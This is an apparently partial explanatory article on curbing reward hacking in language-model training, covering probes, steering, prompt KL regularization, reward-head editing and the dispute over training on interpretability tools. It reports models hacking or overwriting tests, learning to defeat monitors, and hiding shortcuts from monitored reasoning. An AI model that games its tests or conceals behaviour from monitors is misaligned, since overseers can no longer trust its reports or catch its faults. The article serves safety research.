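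These hack rates measure what the models' code did, so a misleading internal reading can't have produced the improvement. It is less clear whether the reading stayed accurate. Wu and Tang rebuilt the direction after training with and without access to the tests, and each time it was almost identical to the original (cosine similarity of at least 0.99). But they checked only models trained without the penalty, and that training gave the models no incentive to change how they represented shortcuts.

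### How accurate a monitor has to be

A benchmark from December 2025, which Wu and Tang cite as concurrent work, used a similar loophole with Qwen3-4B. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its outputs. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and its hack rate reached 79%. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem correctly but still tried to replace the tests.

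The researchers used several monitors to spot hacks during training. They either penalized flagged outputs or excluded them from the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%, and the model became better at programming than one trained without any loophole. Excluding flagged outputs left a hack rate of 0.9%, because the model received no penalty for related behaviour, such as overwriting the tests while also solving the problem.

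A probe that classified 80% of outputs correctly during training reduced hacking to 0% when used as a penalty. Surprisingly, a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, made by randomly reversing 10% of the correct labels, left an average hack rate of 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect something that comes before hacking.

However, the accuracy figures make the result look more puzzling than it is. Each run with the probe penalty contained at most 3 successful hacks among roughly 51,000 outputs, so almost all the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms. The simulated monitor, by contrast, missed one hack in ten. The comparison is also based on only three runs per method, and the simulated monitor's 15% average came from a single run in which hacking rose sharply.

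The researchers explain that run with a simple calculation. A hack earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, which is what most failed honest attempts earned. With 90% of hacks caught, the average was

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

so hacking still paid better than failing honestly. More generally, if a monitor catches a share $q$ of hacks, the penalty $P$ has to satisfy

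$$3.5 - qP < 0.5 \quad \Rightarrow \quad P > \frac{3}{q}$$

The researchers had set the penalty $P$ to 3, which would be enough only for a perfect monitor. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks needs a penalty above 3.33, and one that catches half needs more than 6. But a larger penalty does more harm when the monitor flags an honest solution. In the benchmark, models trained with less accurate monitors were generally worse at programming.

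The probe's success also depended on labelled examples from models that had already learned to exploit this kind of loophole, so its 0% hack rate doesn't show that it would catch an unfamiliar hack. Wu and Tang's direction needed no labelled hacks, which makes it more relevant to unfamiliar ones, but it left much more hacking in place.

In runs where hacking rose sharply, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, and the researchers saw signs that the model was exploiting flaws in the monitors. Models can learn to defeat internal detectors when training rewards it.

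### Steering while the model trains

Steering during training doesn't have to reward a low reading. Preventative steering, for example, pushes the model towards the unwanted trait. It uses a persona vector, a direction for a personality trait that software can extract automatically from a written description of the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains that when the vector is applied during fine-tuning, the model doesn't have to move in that direction to fit the data.

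Suppose a model starts with a reading of 1 along a flattery direction and needs a reading of 5 to reproduce the flattering examples in its training data.

| Steering during training | Change the weights have to supply | Reading once steering stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | 5 |
| +4 (towards flattery) | 0 | 1 |
| −4 (away from flattery) | +8 | 9 |

In this simple model, steering away from flattery during training backfires because training adjusts the weights to compensate. Steering towards flattery supplies it from outside, so training does not push the weights to produce it.

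Concept ablation fine-tuning projects a concept's direction out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, so weight updates that shift activations along that direction have no effect and the model has to fit the examples in some other way. This can work when there is more than one way to fit the examples. A model trained on insecure code, for example, might learn only to write insecure code, or it might become malicious in general. If the direction for malice is unavailable, the narrow habit becomes the easier of the two to learn.

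The method is less promising when the data strongly favours the unwanted concept. The interpretability company Goodfire warns in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that if the data requires a concept, removing its direction from the training updates will eventually fail, because the model will find a new way to express it. Goodfire calls its own principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change.

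This may explain why steering during generation performed poorly in Wu and Tang's experiment. Their models rarely solved the problems honestly, so hacking was by far the easiest way to earn reward, and training could still adjust the weights to produce hacking without the removed direction. Training is less likely to counteract concept ablation when an acceptable alternative fits the data just as well.

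Preventative steering may not carry over easily to reinforcement learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the training text is fixed, so steering towards a trait only changes what the model learns from that text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so steering it towards hacking would probably produce more hacks, which the score would then reinforce.

### Limiting what may change

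A developer can also restrict what training changes without measuring hacking, but making GRPO's usual penalty on drift strong enough to stop hacking can stop the model from learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows this on programming tasks where a model could write its own tests. Without an extra limit, the hack rate reached 49.8% under the system prompt used in training. A strong general penalty on drift brought it to 0%, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper's more targeted penalty also suppressed hacking and kept the improvement in accuracy.

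Prompt KL regularization, the constraint proposed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, is more selective because it applies only while the model reads the task. As a language model processes a prompt, it predicts each next token, and these predictions partly reflect how it understands the text. The method penalises differences between the predictions of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and those of the reference model. In outline, training minimises

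$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{prompt}} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $x_{<t}$ is the prompt up to token $t$, $D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum leaves out the response, so the model remains free to learn better answers.

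Across three tasks, this method kept hack rates below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. These results are stronger than Wu and Tang's, although the two papers used different tasks. The method also needs no examples of hacking and no monitor, so training gives the model no incentive to hide its hacks.

This assumes that a model has to change how it represents the task before it learns to hack. The earlier finding that swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking supports this assumption, but the assumption may not always hold. A model could keep its predictions on the prompt the same while changing other parts of its representation, or start cheating only after repeated failures, as Qwen seemed to do in long coding tasks.

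Another idea is to let the model learn to hack, but in a part that developers can remove afterwards. One researcher added two adapters, or small sets of trainable matrices, to Qwen3-4B in a reduced version of the December 2025 environment. The researcher derived a steering vector from pairs of hacking and clean solutions, then used it to set the adapters' starting values so that the first pointed towards hacking and the second away from it. The researcher hoped that reinforcement learning would store most of the hacking in the first adapter because it would be easiest to learn there.

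With both adapters active, the trained model hacked 52.9% of the time. Resetting the hacking adapter to its starting values reduced this to 19.5%, and the model then solved 17.2% of the problems. But when the researcher reversed the starting directions, the final model hacked only slightly more often, at 22%, and solved about 15%. Much of the reduction may therefore come from discarding half of what the model had learned, whatever that half contained.

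The researcher first tried using steering vectors to identify hacks and send the updates from those hacks to the removable adapter. In an early version of the experiment, a vector for vampires versus werewolves worked as well as one for hacking. The hacks in that version came from a different source than the honest attempts, so almost any meaningful vector could separate them. After the researcher fixed this, no vector built without labels scored above 0.5 out of 1 on a measure that depends mostly on how often a detector's flags are correct.

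That seems to contradict Wu and Tang's excellent detection results, but how common hacks were may explain some of the difference. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of other outputs. If half of all outputs are hacks, about 95% of its flags are correct. If 1% are hacks, only about 15% are. The researcher tested the vectors early, when the model had just begun to hack. Developers most need a detector at that stage, but its flags are also least reliable then because hacks are still rare.

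### Editing the reward model

An internal edit can also target the reward model instead of the model in training. Many reward models turn their final activation $h$ into a score with a single vector of weights, called the reward head:

$$r = w^{\top}h$$

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit this vector so that the score depends less on features of misleading answers. They start with pairs of good and "hacked" answers of similar length and style. In one type of pair, the hacked answer leaves out appropriate caveats. The researchers keep the pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the hacked answer, and average the differences in activation to get a direction for each type of error. If $P$ projects a vector onto the space these directions span, the edit is

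$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Suppose $w = (3, 2)$, where the second entry is the weight on a hacking feature. A good answer with activations (2, 1) scores 8, and a hacked one with (1, 3) scores 9. Setting $\alpha = 1$ changes the reward head to (3, 0) and the scores to 6 and 3. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the reward head becomes (3, −0.5), so the hacking feature counts against an answer.

Across eight reward models, the edit raised the rate of correct preferences on the targeted types of error by an average of 21.1 percentage points. It beat the better of two fine-tuning baselines by 13.7 points. On sycophantic answers, the average rate rose from about 77% to 90%. Liu and colleagues report declines of up to 1.9 points on untargeted errors in three models, although they write that performance on these errors improved in all eight. They chose edit strengths between 1.10 and 2.50, so every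 edited model penalises the hacking features, which could unfairly lower the score of a good answer that shares them.

Liu and colleagues tested their edited reward model on fixed pairs of answers. This is a much easier test than reinforcement learning, where a model keeps searching for whatever scores highest. They did not train a model against the edited reward model, so it is still unknown whether the edit would reduce reward hacking or just redirect it to errors it did not target.

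Redirection is a real possibility because reward models have many faults. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier attempts to correct them. It also found new biases towards particular models' styles and the order of answers. The paper's internal correction reduced the biases it targeted without making the reward models worse overall, but it is meant for simple biases that come from misleading correlations. A reward model may prefer a false claim because it lacks the information to identify it as false, and removing a direction would not add that information.

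This design puts the least pressure of the four on the trained model's own activations, because the edit does not change them. It is also the furthest from goal selection, since the model still learns its goals from a score.

### The dispute over training on interpretability

Some safety researchers call training a model on the output of interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" because they want to save these tools for an independent check on the finished model, such as a test for hidden deception. If training penalises a bad reading and the reading then improves, the model may have changed its behaviour or only how it represents that behaviour, and the developer can no longer use the tool to tell which.

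Google saw something similar with written reasoning, which developers also use to monitor models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

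*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details about the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, so hacking had apparently increased. If those features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. Anyone relying only on the written reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less.

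Activations might not respond in the same way. A model can leave a remark out of its reasoning without losing any ability, but it may need an internal representation of a shortcut to take it. Supporters of research on this question also give other reasons for it. They argue that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that proxies based on internals aren't obviously worse than those based on outputs. Internals may also show things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being watched. Some supporters also doubt that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final test. If it isn't, training on it would sacrifice less than critics fear.

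Goodfire hopes to go beyond penalties by choosing what a model learns from each example. In its illustration, a text solves mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate, and ordinary training teaches the model both. Goodfire breaks the update down into labelled features so that a developer could accept the mathematics and reject the voice. A critic replied that this would be safe only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part of the update, because the unwanted lesson could otherwise end up in the parts they didn't understand.

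Goodfire also reports an experiment on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The reward for reinforcement learning came from a probe run on a frozen copy of the model. The method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations.

Because the probe reads a frozen copy, the trained model can affect the reading only through the text it writes, so it isn't rewarded for hiding a hallucination internally. But this also makes the probe a kind of reward model, which scores outputs using another network's activations. The trained model could still learn to write text that the probe scores incorrectly, which is the usual Goodhart's law risk with any reward model. Goodfire's design therefore protects the internal check better than a penalty on the model's own activations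 would, but it doesn't remove that risk.

Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing, so that the tests remain an independent check. Training needs tools that use little compute, while a final test could use slower and more thorough ones. Goodfire acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training that makes one tool less reliable might also affect the others.

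Even some supporters of this research are wary of retraining a probe regularly during training. A new probe might catch hacks that the old one missed, but each new version pushes the model further towards representations that no probe can read. If researchers use a single frozen probe, they may still be able to train another one afterwards to check the result.

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Critics think a method should be shown not to conceal reward hacking before companies adopt it, but they expect companies to adopt any method that seems to reduce reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it conceals the problem. Supporters reply that only experiments can show which methods damage which tools. They expect frontier companies to adopt such methods slowly because changing a large training system is difficult and risky. Others think adding a probe's output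 to the reward would take only a few days.
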